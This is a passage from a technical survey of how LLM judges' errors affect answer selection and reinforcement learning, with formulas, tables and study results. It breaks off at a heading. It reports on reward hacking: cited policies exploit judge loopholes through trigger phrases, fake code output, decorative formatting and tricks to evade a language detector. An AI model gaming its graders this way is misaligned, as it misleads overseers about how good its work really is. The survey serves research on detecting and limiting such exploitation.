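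$$E\left[\max_j e_j\right] \leq \frac{\ln N}{\theta} + \frac{\theta v}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\theta = \sqrt{2\ln N / v}$, where it equals

$$\sqrt{2v\ln N}$$

This holds even if the errors of different answers aren't independent. By a similar argument, the expected loss in quality from the choice is at most $2\sqrt{2v\ln N}$, because a worse answer can be chosen over the best one only if the errors make up for the difference in quality.

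In an invented example, suppose $\mathrm{Var}(c) = 0.25$ and $\mathrm{Var}(u) = 1$. With 64 answers, the bound is 3.22 for one verdict per answer, 1.53 for 32 and 1.44 for unlimited verdicts, so verdicts beyond the first 32 barely lower it. With 4,096 answers and unlimited verdicts, the bound rises to 2.04, because a large shared error is more likely among more answers.

These figures are upper limits, and the actual overstatement is usually smaller. Hu and Tang note that the largest of four draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.03, while the formula $\sqrt{2\ln 4}$ gives 1.67. Differences in quality reduce the overstatement further, since some of the winner's high score is then real. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives an exact formula for normally distributed quality and errors. With $m_N$ for the average of the largest of N standard normal draws, the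 winner's expected overstatement is

$$\frac{v}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(t) + v}}\; m_N$$

The table applies this to the example with $\mathrm{Var}(t) = 1$ and an average quality of zero. The shared error column shows how much of the overstatement comes from $c$.

| Answers | Verdicts each | Upper bound | Expected overstatement | Shared error in it | Quality of the winner | Quality of the best answer |
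|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 3.22 | 1.95 | 0.39 | 1.56 | 2.34 |
| 64 | 32 | 1.53 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 2.07 | 2.34 |
| 64 | Unlimited | 1.44 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 2.10 | 2.34 |
| 4,096 | Unlimited | 2.04 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 3.24 | 3.63 |

Extra verdicts here produce a better winner with a less overstated score. But the winner's shared error rises from 0.39 to 0.52, because with less noise the choice depends more closely on $t + c$, which includes the shared error $c$. Scoring the winner again with fresh calls would remove the random part of the overstatement, which is most of it with one verdict per answer, but not the shared part.

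### When more answers make the choice worse

In the table, the winner keeps getting better as the number of answers grows, even though its score becomes more inflated. This depends on the assumption that very large errors are as rare as very high quality, which a loophole can break.

Suppose a policy is right 30% of the time. The judge passes right answers 80% of the time and ordinary wrong answers 20% of the time, but one answer in a thousand is wrong and contains a loophole that the judge passes 99% of the time. With unlimited verdicts on each answer, best-of-N selection picks the answer with the highest pass rate, so it picks a right answer only when there is at least one and no answer has the loophole. The probability of this is $0.999^N - 0.699^N$, which is 30% for one answer, 98% for 16, 94% for 64 and only 2% for 4,096. The judge is the same in each case, but a sample of 4,096 answers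 almost always includes one with the loophole.

The loophole accounts for only about 2% of the variance of the shared error in this example, so measuring that variance gives little warning of it. Putting the variance into the formula gives a limit of 0.76 for 4,096 answers, but the average overstatement, relative to the judge's average error, is 0.89. The limit fails because a rare but very large error violates the proof's assumption. Afrin and Shihab also warn that variance alone doesn't show how common extreme errors are. They extend the bound to searches that use earlier scores to decide which answers to try next, but only if the errors still satisfy the same assumption as the search proceeds. Training a policy on the judge's scores can break that condition.

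Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that selecting from more answers can make the result worse even without rare loopholes. In their mathematical model, answers are numbers and the judge prefers those close to its own target, which may differ from the true value. With enough answers, selection finds one very close to the judge's target. If the truth lies between the policy's typical answer and that target, choosing from more answers first moves the result towards the truth and then past it. When the judge's target is close to the truth, more answers always help.

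Halder and Pehlevan saw the same pattern with real models on GSM8K. When Mistral-7B judged Llama-3-8B's solutions using a simple prompt, the error was lowest at an intermediate number of solutions. With a grader trained to check each step of a solution, the error kept falling almost steadily as solutions were added. They present this as qualitative support for their theory. The best number of solutions therefore depends on the judge and can't be found from its scores alone.

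### An audit on math problems

Afrin and Shihab tested their account on 320 GSM8K problems, where the answer key gives each solution's true quality. They had SmolLM2-360M, a very small language model, write 32 solutions to each problem, and five reward models from three families score them. They compared every possible panel of these reward models, from single models to all five. They used 200 of the problems to fit and check their methods and measured the results on the other 120.

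Averaging all five models' scores reduced the overstatement in the selected answer's score much more than it improved the selection itself. Compared with the average single model, the panel picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The overstatement fell by 0.107 (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139) on a scale where a correct solution is worth 1.

Even the panel usually failed to pick a correct solution when there was one. At least one of the 32 solutions was correct for 44 of the 120 test problems, and selecting by the panel's mean score found a correct one for 12 of those 44. Using each solution's lowest score, penalising disagreement, and weighting the models by how their errors varied together each found 13. A difference of one problem is far too small to show that any of these rules beats the mean.

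The evidence is narrow. It comes from one task, and the policy solved only about 3% of the problems on a single try, so there were few correct solutions to find. The graders were scalar reward models, which return the same number on every call, so the audit covers combining scores from different graders but not repeated verdicts from one grader.

An earlier test by Afrin and Shihab found a similar pattern. With answers from the same small policy, using four reward models instead of one reduced the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80, but the loss in quality compared with the best available answer fell only from 1.80 to 1.62. The four models were worth about 1.6 independent ones. These figures are harder to interpret because the added models may have been better than the first, and because the "true" quality scores came from another reward model.

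### Measuring quality from outside

Separating the two errors requires answers whose quality is known from another source. Arbuzov describes how to do it. Repeated scores on the same answer show how large the random error is. The difference between the mean score and the known quality then shows the shared error, apart from the small amount of noise left in the mean. Across a set of answers,

$$\mathrm{Var}(c) = \mathrm{Var}(\bar{s} - t) - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{k}$$

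where the spread of the repeated scores supplies $\mathrm{Var}(u)$. An answer key or a program's test suite can provide $t$ for some tasks. For essays or medical advice, developers often use a stronger model's score instead, and that score has errors of its own.

Suppose the outside score is $t + n$, where $n$ is its error. Subtracting it from the judge's mean leaves $c + \bar{u} - n$. If $n$ is unrelated to the judge's errors, the measured variance is

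$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{k} + \mathrm{Var}(n)$$

The outside model's noise is the same for all $k$ scores of an answer, so it looks exactly like shared error in the judge. In the example above, an outside score with $\mathrm{Var}(n) = 0.5$ would raise the estimate of the shared error variance from 0.25 to 0.75. Collecting more verdicts from the judge wouldn't reduce this overestimate.

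If the outside model makes the same mistakes as the judge, the measurement instead understates the judge's shared error. When both overrate an answer by the same amount, $n$ equals $c$, and the subtraction removes the error the developer wanted to find. The judge could then appear to have no shared error.

Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside measures with errors $n_1$ and $n_2$. Each gives its own estimate of the judge's error, and multiplying the two estimates and averaging over answers gives

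$$E\left[(c + \bar{u} - n_1)(c + \bar{u} - n_2)\right] = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{k}$$

if all the errors average zero and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are unrelated to each other and to the judge's errors. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, one noisy measure gave estimates of up to 1.63, while two together always gave about 0.62. The simulation built in the independence that the method needs, however. Two similar language models probably don't have it, so a program that checks answers, combined with a model, is a safer pair.

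Two outside models can also measure quality differently. Afrin and Shihab compared reward models from the Llama and Mistral families. The models' rankings correlated at 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where answers that one model scored highly tended to get low scores from the other. A developer who checked a judge against one model could reach a very different conclusion with the other.

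Even when one of the two measures is an exact answer key, a useful guarantee requires a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab tried to compute one from pairs of solutions to 80 GSM8K problems. The estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for the small sample was 0.61, so the limits were no tighter than the range of the scores. They calculate that reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would require about 100,000 pairs.

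## Training a policy against an average or a majority vote

Unlike best-of-N selection, training builds the judge's errors into the policy. A developer who takes $k$ verdicts per answer can use their average or their majority as the reward, and loopholes affect the two rewards differently. The derivation in the next two subsections follows from the definitions given earlier and doesn't come from a published paper.

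### What averaging does to the reward

Each pass/fail verdict $b_i$ on an answer with acceptance rate $p$ has an expected value of $p$, so

$$E\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\right] = p, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\right) = \frac{p(1-p)}{k}$$

The expected reward is $p$ whether the developer takes one verdict or averages a thousand. A policy's expected reward is the average of $p$ over the answers it writes, so the policy that scores best with one verdict also scores best with 32. If that policy exploits a loophole, averaging doesn't lower the expected reward for doing so. It only reduces the random variation of the reward around $p$, which makes each update more reliable.

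*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) makes the same point about scoring on a fixed test, where averaging 16 evaluations raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5% but did not change the bias.

Averaging verdicts can make the training signal much more reliable. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses how often random judge error gives an answer an advantage with the wrong sign. Suppose an answer's quality is one standard deviation above its group's mean, and the judge's random error is normally distributed with a standard deviation twice as large. In a large group, the answer gets a positive advantage 69% of the time with one verdict, 84% with the average of four and 98% with the average of 16. By the same arithmetic, averaging makes training more certain to reinforce a bad answer that the judge overrates on every call.

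GRPO adds a complication. If the advantage is only centred, meaning the reward minus the group's mean, then any estimate of the reward that is right on average also gives an update that is right on average. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proves this for rewards that a stronger grader corrects on a random sample of answers. Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which itself depends on $k$. In a large group it is approximately

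$$\sigma \approx \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(p) + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{k}}$$

where the variance and the expectation run over the answers to one question. If half the answers have $p = 0.6$ and half have $p = 0.4$, the expected advantage of the better half is about 0.2 with one verdict, 0.76 with 32 and 1 with unlimited verdicts. Averaging therefore makes the updates larger as well as steadier, even when the difference between 0.6 and 0.4 comes entirely from shared error. It also changes how much weight each question gets, so the policy at the end of training may differ somewhat when improving on one question makes it worse on another.

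### What a majority vote does to the reward

With an odd number of votes, the chance that the majority passes an answer is

$$M_k(p) = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

This replaces $p$ as the expected reward.

| Acceptance rate, or average of any number | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
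| 40% | 35% | 32% | 0% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 0% |

Training against a majority vote instead of an average reduces the incentive to use loopholes that usually fail to pass the judge, but increases the incentive to use those that usually pass. For example, the expected reward roughly halves for a loophole that passes 30% of the time and rises for one that passes 80% of the time.

$M_k(p)$ always rises with $p$, so on a single question the answer with the highest acceptance rate still gets the most reward. The vote matters when the policy can't reliably write that answer and has to choose between an honest attempt and a loophole. In an invented example, a judge passes right answers 90% of the time and ordinary wrong answers 10% of the time. The table compares honest attempts with two loopholes.

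| | Average of any number | Majority of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions: honest attempt, right 30% of the time | 34% | 30% |
| Hard questions: loophole with $p$ = 0.37 | 37% | 27% |
| Easier questions: honest attempt, right 70% of the time | 66% | 70% |
| Easier questions: loophole with $p$ = 0.63 | 63% | 73% |

On the hard questions, averaging favours the loophole and voting favours honest work. On the easier ones it is the other way round.

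Voting also creates more ties among answers that the judge usually passes. Suppose a group has four answers with $p = 0.95$ and four with $p = 0.8$. With one verdict per answer, all eight pass in 33% of such groups. With a majority vote over five verdicts, all eight pass in 78%, and those groups give GRPO no training signal even though half the answers have a clearly higher acceptance rate. Finer rewards had the opposite effect in the 2026 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, where they reduced ties.

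Both calculations assume that the verdict on a given answer varies from call to call. But a loophole can also pass on 60% of questions because the judge always accepts it on those questions and always rejects it on the rest. In that case, a majority vote leaves the pass rate at 60%, however many votes the developer takes.

### Random errors mostly slow training

Most experiments on faulty rewards start with an exact grader and add errors to it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on some property of the question or the answer. A loophole that gets wrong answers passed 80% of the time causes systematic errors in this sense, even though the verdicts vary between samples.

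They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote four answers to each of 64 new problems. The table shows how often a single answer from the trained policy was right on 500 fresh problems.

| Error in the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random: 20% of wrong answers pass | 84.0% | 89.7% |
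| Random: 50% of wrong answers pass | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random: 20% of right answers fail | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Random: 50% of right answers fail | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Systematic: right answers in a common format fail | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Systematic: answers within 10% of the right number pass | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Systematic: answers with a certain polite word pass | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Systematic: answers with the name of a programming language pass | 0.6% | 2.0% |

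Random errors lowered Qwen's performance by at most 3.4 points and OLMo's by between 3.8 and 13.5 points. "Slower learning" can therefore still produce a noticeably worse model when the number of training steps is fixed.

Extra verdicts could recover at most these losses. If a judge passes 20% of wrong answers at random, a majority vote of five verdicts passes 5.8% of them. Even removing the error entirely would have improved Qwen by 1.6 points and OLMo by 3.8.

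A formula that Gupta and Joshi take from several of the papers they survey explains why training tolerates so much random error. With a false-positive rate $\rho^+$ and a false-negative rate $\rho^-$, the expected gap in reward between right and wrong answers is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

As long as $J$ is positive, right answers earn more reward on average than wrong ones, so training moves in the right direction, but more slowly. With both error rates at 20%, $J$ is 0.6, and a majority vote of five raises it to 0.88. Averaging leaves $J$ at 0.6 but reduces the noise around it. With both rates at 60%, $J$ is −0.2 and training favours wrong answers. A majority vote of five makes this worse by lowering $J$ to −0.37.

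Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested whether more compute makes up for random errors in the rewards. They trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K, flipped correct and incorrect rewards at rates from 0 to 50%, and had the policy write 8, 16 or 32 answers per problem. More answers helped at every error rate. On the larger model, each doubling added about 3.4 points, but the gap between noisy and clean rewards persisted when the number of answers was equal. In a further test, training with 64 answers per problem and 30% of rewards flipped beat training with four answers and none flipped.

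They also conclude that false negatives do more harm than false positives, but their evidence is weak. They ran each setting once, and their fitted curve predicts that, with no false positives, accuracy is higher at a false-negative rate of 27% than at zero. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, which kind of error did more harm depended on the model.

Gupta and Joshi describe further exceptions. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. In another, flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In a third, losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model. However, that study's training setup left out a standard safeguard, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

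A developer who wants less noise in the updates can collect more verdicts per answer or more answers per question. More answers reduce the noise from both the judge's random error and the random variation in the policy's answers, while more verdicts reduce only the noise from the judge. More verdicts are the better choice only if a verdict takes much less compute than an answer or the judge is very inconsistent. None of the studies discussed here compares the two at equal compute.

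### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The systematic errors in the table had very different effects. False negatives did little damage when the policy could avoid them. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues marked every English answer wrong, so almost no answer earned a reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic.

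False positives led to two worse outcomes. When the polite word triggered them, accuracy rose and then stalled well below the level reached with clean training, an outcome Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. The policy put the word at the start of mostly correct solutions, but once nearly every answer earned full reward, it had nothing left to learn from. When the name of the programming language triggered the false positives, accuracy collapsed. The policy began to write code and make up its output instead of doing the calculation.

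To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$. Let $S_t$ be the set of answers containing the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ the advantage that answer $y$ would have under a perfect grader. Then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

A positive conditional advantage means that answers with the trigger are better than average to begin with. They trained 51 more policies, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and frequent phrases with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly disappeared before doing harm, while rare phrases with a positive one could still spread. One phrase with a negative conditional advantage appeared in 12.8% of the starting policy's answers and drove accuracy down to 2%. Another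 had almost the same conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9% of answers, and that policy reached 89% accuracy.

The grader's error rate before training poorly predicted how good the trained policy would be. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the right number initially accepted fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced worse policies. The result also depended on the type of starting model. A Qwen model that had already been trained to follow instructions never wrote the name of the programming language, so the trigger that ruined the other models had no effect on it.

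The main patterns held across three random seeds, two variants of GRPO and a 32-billion-parameter model. However, the task was simple arithmetic and the errors were artificial. A real judge has many overlapping errors instead of one clean rule.

### Triggers that pass only some of the time

In the runs above, every answer with the trigger passed. Egashira and colleagues also tried passing such answers with a fixed probability, which is how a single sampled verdict treats a loophole with acceptance rate $p$. For the trigger that caused collapse, the results were:

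- **At 100%**, accuracy collapsed to almost zero.
- **At 80%**, learning was much slower but accuracy didn't stay at zero. Qwen's accuracy first fell, then began to recover after about 100 steps, and ended below the level of clean training.
- **At 50%**, the policy didn't exploit the trigger and learned almost as fast as with a perfect grader.

Training with the triggers that caused a plateau also improved as the probability fell.

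A theoretical result suggests why. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study a simplified policy that chooses among a fixed set of answers. If the answers have no features in common, the policy's preference for answer $y$ grows at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the current probability of the answer, $r(y)$ its expected reward and $V$ the policy's current average reward. An answer gains only if it earns more than the average, and it gains faster if the policy already writes it often.

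A trigger that passes half the time is no longer reinforced once the policy's average reward exceeds one half, and right answers alone can raise the average above that. A trigger that passes 80% of the time can take over for a while, but a group full of such answers has an average reward of only 0.8, so a right answer that always passes still has an advantage. If the trigger always passes, a right answer gets no more reward than the trigger does, so training doesn't move the policy back toward right answers.

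The same reasoning shows how extra verdicts could affect recovery. Take a large group in which nearly every answer uses the loophole and a single right answer always passes. The table gives that right answer's expected advantage under GRPO, in units of the group's standard deviation. (These figures are calculated, not measured.)

| How often the loophole passes | One verdict | Average of 5 | Majority of 5 |
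|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.53 | 3.42 | 2.27 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 1.12 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the 80% loophole, averaging five verdicts more than doubles the push back towards right answers, and a majority vote halves it. The average gives the right answer a larger advantage than the vote does against any loophole that passes more than about 18% of the time, but not always, while the vote does better against weaker loopholes. The expected reward alone doesn't show the benefit of averaging's stronger push, which depends on the judge passing right answers more often than the loophole. If the judge passes the loophole more often, averaging strengthens the push towards the loophole instead.

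Voting could also lead the policy to exploit a loophole it would otherwise ignore. In these experiments, the policy switched from ignoring a loophole to exploiting it at a pass rate somewhere between 50% and 80%. A loophole that passes 65% of the time would pass 76% of the time under a majority vote of five. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

### Which loophole a policy exploits first

A policy can exploit only what it sometimes writes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined this with the judge's error rate into a single prediction. If the policy writes $N$ answers per step, produces a certain pattern in a share $\hat{p}$ of them, and the judge passes the pattern at a rate $\mathrm{FPR}$, then the pattern's exposure is

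$$N \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \mathrm{FPR}$$

This is the number of rewarded uses to expect per step at the start of training.

They used 14 known patterns that fool judges of mathematics answers, such as stray symbols or a bare claim to be right. The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, initially wrote one of these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers. So before training, they fine-tuned it on its own correct answers with some replaced by the patterns, and varied how often each pattern appeared.

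Across 36 main runs with seven judges, the policy exploited a loophole in 12. In all 12, the first loophole it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That loophole was also the one the judge passed most often in only six of these runs, and the one the policy wrote most often in only two. Six further runs had only two planted patterns each, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of the simpler predictions about which would be exploited first. Exposure predicted the first loophole correctly in all six.

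In one of these runs, the policy wrote pattern A in 2.5% of its answers and pattern B in 0.7%. The judge passed A on 69% of problems and B on 86%. With 256 answers per step, the exposures were 4.3 and 1.5. Exploitation of A began at step 40 and of B at step 50, and by the end of training B had replaced A. Lyu and colleagues explain the change much as Shang and colleagues' formula does. Early on, a pattern's growth depends on how quickly it collects rewards. Once A fills most of each group, the group's average reward is close to A's acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge passes more often can still gain. In all six runs where a second loophole spread later, the judge passed it more often than the first.

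Training therefore tends to end with strong loopholes, which a majority vote would strengthen further if the judge's verdicts varied from call to call. If the 69% for pattern A were the chance that it passes a single call, a majority of five would raise that chance to 82% and the exposure to 5.2, so exploitation should start sooner. The same vote would cut the exposure of a pattern that passes 30% of the time almost in half. For most of these judges, however, the rate is the share of problems on which the pattern passes. Five of the seven ran without random sampling and would return essentially the same verdict every time, so a vote would have changed almost nothing, and policies still exploited several of these judges.

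Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. In a group of eight answers of which a share $q$ passes, each passing answer gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the vulnerable judges passed about 21% of answers to hard problems and about 64% to easy ones, so a passed answer had an advantage of roughly 1.8 on a hard problem and 0.7 on an easy one. An exploit found by chance on a hard problem is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so GRPO reinforces it strongly.

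The study's main limitation is that Lyu and colleagues planted the loopholes. In most of the main runs, the planted patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than ordinary data would contain. The results show which of several available loopholes a small policy exploits first, but not how often a policy would find one on its own.

### A better judge compared with more votes

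Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies on a score computed from the judge's probability of answering "Yes", so there was no sampling error for extra votes to remove. The policies solved GSM8K problems, and the judges saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer.

The table shows the results for the smaller policy, which had 0.5 billion parameters and solved 33% of the test problems before training. The last column measures how much training increased the rate at which the judge passes wrong answers. It is 0 if that rate did not change and 1 if the judge passes every wrong answer.

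| Judge | Accuracy after 150 steps | Answers the judge passes, before and after | Increase in fooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9% | 68% → 100% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 25% | 57% → 91% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% | 47% → 58% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11% | 60% → 91% | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 60% → 88% | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2% | 62% → 100% | 0.99 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 21% | 59% → 94% | 0.85 |

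Every judge passed more answers after training, but accuracy never rose by more than a few points at any stage and usually fell. A larger judge from the same family was fooled less. Size was a poor predictor across families, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85. Across all 12 combinations of judge and policy, judges that were better at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers before training were fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69.

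The answers that fooled the judges were mostly fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A judge has to add the numbers to catch this error, and the 7B Qwen judge scored the answer 0.82.

When Wang used the answer key as the reward instead, a larger policy with 1.5 billion parameters gained 5.4 points, but the smaller one showed no clear gain. The judges therefore don't fully explain why the smaller policy failed to improve, although the weakest judges probably did cause its steep falls in accuracy. The judges also wrote no reasoning. Averaging over many written lines of reasoning could produce a better verdict than the single-word probability does, so these results don't show that votes from a reasoning judge would fail in the same way.

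A judge that scores better on a fixed test isn't necessarily better for training. Lyu and colleagues compared a fine-tuned judge, which was 97.9% accurate on the policy's own answers, with the model it was trained from, which was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in one. The fine-tuned judge accepted some of the exploited patterns far more often, which its overall accuracy didn't show.

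An accidental case shows that a judge can be very consistent once a policy has learned to exploit it. In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GPT-4o as the judge, which compared each answer with a reference answer. On held-out questions, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the trained policy's answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. The policy had learned to use headings, bullet points and invented background sections. When Su ran the judge five times on each answer, 95 to 97% of the answers got the same grade every time. A majority of five could therefore differ from a single verdict on at most about 5% of answers, far too few to close the gap.

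Su also had GPT-4o add similar formatting to answers from other models without changing their content. On the same question set, this raised the share marked correct by 11 to 12 percentage points. Only one of 16 training runs had this problem, and it didn't recur after Su switched to a much shorter judge prompt. That change fixed an error that repeated calls to the judge would have barely reduced.

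### Training runs with several verdicts

Gupta and Joshi's survey lists the methods researchers have tried against faulty rewards and the errors each has been tested against. It lists combining the verdicts of several judges as "Not tested in RL". Later work has begun to train on combined scores from different models, and *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) found that a plain average didn't beat the best single judge. The errors that one judge's verdicts share differ from those of another judge, so this result is little evidence about combining repeated verdicts from a single judge.

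Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, came close to running the missing experiment. They trained judges to pick the better of two stories and found that a majority of 5 or 16 verdicts gave modest gains on a fixed test. Because of the cost, they used only one verdict for each order of the two stories when training their policies, and they dropped pairs where the two verdicts favored different stories.

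Their results also give reason to doubt that the fixed-test gain carries over to training. At every size, judges that reasoned before the verdict were more accurate on the fixed test than judges that answered directly, but training on the direct judges' verdicts produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's quality rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, while the policy trained with a direct judge of the same size reached 961. These ratings came from a larger AI judge, not from human readers. The two kinds of judge had also been trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

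One study does vary the number of votes during training. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, have the policy write a group of answers and ask the judge which is better in each pair. They repeat each comparison several times, take the majority, and reward each answer for the number of comparisons it wins:

$$r(o_i) = \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[o_i \text{ beats } o_j]$$

where $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. They report that more votes per comparison led to better policies, with smaller gains at higher numbers. This is the best direct evidence that repeated verdicts can help in training. It fits the idea that voting removes random error, which slows learning.

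This doesn't show what happens to loopholes. The derivation above applies to comparisons too. If the judge prefers an answer with a loophole to an honest one 80% of the time, the answer with the loophole wins 94% of majority votes. Overall, the method raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test that another AI judge scores, from 35.8% to 41.3%, but most of that gain may come from ranking answers instead of scoring them. The method also gained 4.4 points on MMLU-Redux, a test with an answer key, so at least part of the overall improvement is real.

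No published training run appears to vary how many pass/fail verdicts or scores one judge gives each answer while tracking true quality separately. The claim that a majority vote strengthens strong loopholes in training therefore rests on the derivation and on the runs with triggers that pass 50%, 80% or 100% of the time. A direct test would train the same policy against one verdict, an average of five and a majority of five, using questions with a hidden answer key, and record how often the judge passes each loophole on repeated calls.

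## Using the policy's own majority answer as the reward

A developer with neither a judge nor an answer key can still use a majority vote to produce a reward. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled many solutions to each question from the policy, treated the most common final answer as correct, and rewarded the solutions that reached it. They call this test-time reinforcement learning because they trained on the test questions, without the answers. The policy is also the voter, so errors that its samples share enter the reward directly, and each update also changes the voter.

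One training step on a question works as follows:

1. The policy writes 64 solutions.
2. A program extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each solution and finds the most common one, $\hat{a}$.
3. Each solution gets the reward $r_i = \mathbf{1}(a_i = \hat{a})$, which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
4. GRPO updates the policy on 32 of the solutions.
5. When the question comes up again, the updated policy votes again, so the label can change.

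This method takes one vote per question, whereas a judge that votes on verdicts takes a separate vote on each answer. A solution's reward depends on how many other solutions give the same final answer, and its reasoning is not checked. As in self-consistency, the "majority answer" is just the most common one, and the method needs final answers that a program can compare.

### Wrong labels, mostly right rewards

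When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, the majority answer was right on only 37% of the questions at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were right. A wrong solution correctly gets a reward of 0 even when the majority answer is wrong, unless it gives that same answer. The policy's wrong answers were scattered, and the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the samples.

If the majority answer is correct, every reward is correct. If it is wrong, the solutions that match it (a share $m$) are wrongly rewarded and the correct solutions (a share $c$) wrongly go unrewarded, so the share of correct rewards is $1 - m - c$. The two percentages above imply that only about 13% of the rewards were wrong on questions with a wrong majority.

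The share of rewards that are correct makes this reward look better than it is. In an invented example, 10 of 64 solutions give the same wrong answer, 8 give the right one and the other 46 give scattered wrong answers. The rewards are 72% correct, but every positive reward goes to a wrong solution. Across all 64, the advantage is +2.32 for the 10 matching solutions and −0.43 for everything else, including the 8 correct ones. The 46 scattered solutions are correctly given zero, but this doesn't help the right answer, which also gets zero. Direct progress has to come from the questions where the majority is right, because there all the positive advantage goes to correct solutions.

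Wrong answers can also scatter only if a question has enough possible answers. With only two, a wrong majority makes every reward wrong. The limited number of options may partly explain why the method gained little on GPQA, where the questions are multiple choice.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
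| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains on the two mathematics tests are large, and on MATH-500 the method came close to the accuracy reached by training on the same questions with the answer key. But better mathematics probably explains only part of the improvement. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did worse on the easiest MATH-500 problems (25.9%) than on those of medium difficulty (36.3%), and its solutions to the easiest ones averaged 2,339 tokens under a limit of 3,072. Training cut that average to 624 tokens and raised accuracy on those problems to 71.2%, so the policy may largely have learned to finish its solutions properly.

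Evidence cited by Gupta and Joshi gives a further reason to discount the Qwen2.5-Math results. In one study, random rewards raised the 7B model's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. They also cite evidence that the model had already seen many of these problems. The gains are smaller with models that already follow instructions well. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a separate set of problems, and its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.2% with either majority-answer rewards or an answer key.

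### Why the majority becomes unanimous

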